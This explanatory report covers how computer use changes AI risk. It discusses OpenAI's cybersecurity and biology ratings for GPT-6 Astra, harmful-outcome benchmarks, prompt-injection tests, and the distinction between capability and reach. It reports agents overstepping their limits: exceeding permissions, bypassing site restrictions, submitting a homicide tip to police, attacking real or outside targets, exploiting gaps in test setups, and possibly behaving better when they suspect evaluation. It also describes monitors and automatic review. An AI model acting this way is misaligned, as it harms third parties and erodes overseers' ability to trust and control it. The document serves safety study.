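The case of ChatGPT agent is less clear because OpenAI introduced a newly trained model together with a browser, a terminal and connections to users' accounts. OpenAI rated the agent High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had warned a month earlier that its coming models would probably reach that level, and it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating three weeks after the agent's launch. Better scientific knowledge and reasoning therefore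 probably mattered more than the ability to click, though web search and data analysis may have contributed. The agent stayed below High in cybersecurity, where a browser and a terminal might seem most useful.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can do either of the following:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
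- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI also advertised Astra as the best model at computer use, but the system card doesn't link this to the model's advance in cybersecurity. The card's cybersecurity tests mostly give the model source code or finished programs, along with tools for analysing them, and none measures how well it operates ordinary software by clicking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which first warned in August that Astra might be Critical, mentions gains in agentic coding and cybersecurity.

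GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful comparison because it could already use a computer and OpenAI rated it only High. Astra's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra scored 88.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9%. The cybersecurity gain therefore looks much larger than the gain in computer use, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Better planning over long tasks could have helped with both, but OpenAI published no test of this.

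The strongest evidence for the Critical rating comes from trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised without giving the model ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. There is therefore little published evidence that Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems, although OpenAI is withholding details while the software's makers fix the flaws.

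According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards must guard against both misuse by criminals and harmful actions the model takes without permission. At first, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

### Computer-use safety scores

A model that can send emails and make purchases can do harm without any skill at hacking. OpenAI's internal computer-use safety benchmark measures how often a model causes an unintended harmful outcome, such as OpenAI's examples of deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. The launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives these results, where lower is better:

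| Model | Harmful outcomes | With automatic review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

In automatic review, a second model checks risky actions and can block them. This review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by 17.7 points, almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. A system can therefore become much safer without any change to its main model.

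The system card reports similar tests in workplace software, where the overall rate fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra. OpenAI doesn't explain why these figures differ from those in the launch table, but the harness may be one reason. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and data leaks from 14.1% to 4.3%. By default, OpenAI gives the model a policy on when to ask the user for approval. With this policy, the overall rate was 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0% for Astra, but Astra's data leaks didn't fall.

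OpenAI chose difficult cases with unclear instructions and confusing permissions, so rates in everyday use should be much lower. The improvement is also less certain because Astra may behave better when it suspects a test. In Apollo Research's deception tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI says it ran the benchmark during Astra's training. If the results influenced that training, the benchmark is a less independent check.

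Outsiders can also cause harm by hiding instructions in the pages and messages that an agent reads. The testing company Gray Swan tried such attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% succeeded against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Good behaviour in conversation doesn't always carry over to a new modality. GPT-4o's refusals transferred well to speech, with safe responses to 93% of test requests, against 95% in text. But NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse when they operated a computer through its screen. In some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help with serious crimes. A text-only safety test would have missed this weakness.

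### Capability and reach

A model's capability is what it can do with a given set of tools and permissions. Its reach is the set of real systems, accounts and people that it can affect. Computer use usually increases both, but the two can change separately. A rough formula shows why a developer needs to track them both:

expected harm = number of tasks × share that go wrong × average damage

GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful outcomes on the safety benchmark is about a ninth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If customers gave Astra nine times as many similar tasks as Sol, the two models would cause about the same number of harmful outcomes. Giving Astra access to a company's payment system instead of a test account would increase the average damage, even if the model itself didn't change.

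Dots, which OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026, are agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and extend what it can access without changing the model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working across a user's email and messages. OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings for biology and cybersecurity but added tests of longer work. In one test, a dot had to remember what it was allowed to do through a series of related tasks. When OpenAI increased the number of intermediate tasks from five to ten, the share of runs in which the dot exceeded its permission rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, though none of the violations was severe.

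Even a weak model can do harm if it has access to real websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Filling in the form took no dangerous expertise, and it would have been harmless on a copy of the website.

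Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which reduced Claude's reach but not its capability. It had already taken similar precautions when it launched computer use in 2024, saying it had systems to steer Claude away from interacting with government websites. The 2026 incidents happened in testing and internal use, where protections can differ from those in a product.

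A model may also be too willing to act, so access is only part of the explanation. While assessing several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a record of one to make it clearer that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked them. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

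Clear limits reduced attacks on outside targets in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises and what looked like accidental internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The simulation involved no real systems, and Astra sometimes noticed that the setting was artificial, so it could behave differently with real access.

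Companies can also limit what a model can reach. OpenAI lets business customers restrict Astra to approved websites and programs and control what it uploads and downloads. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic found models using gaps that its own staff had left in the test setup, but no case of a model breaking through its sandbox, the software barrier around a test, to reach forbidden outside systems.
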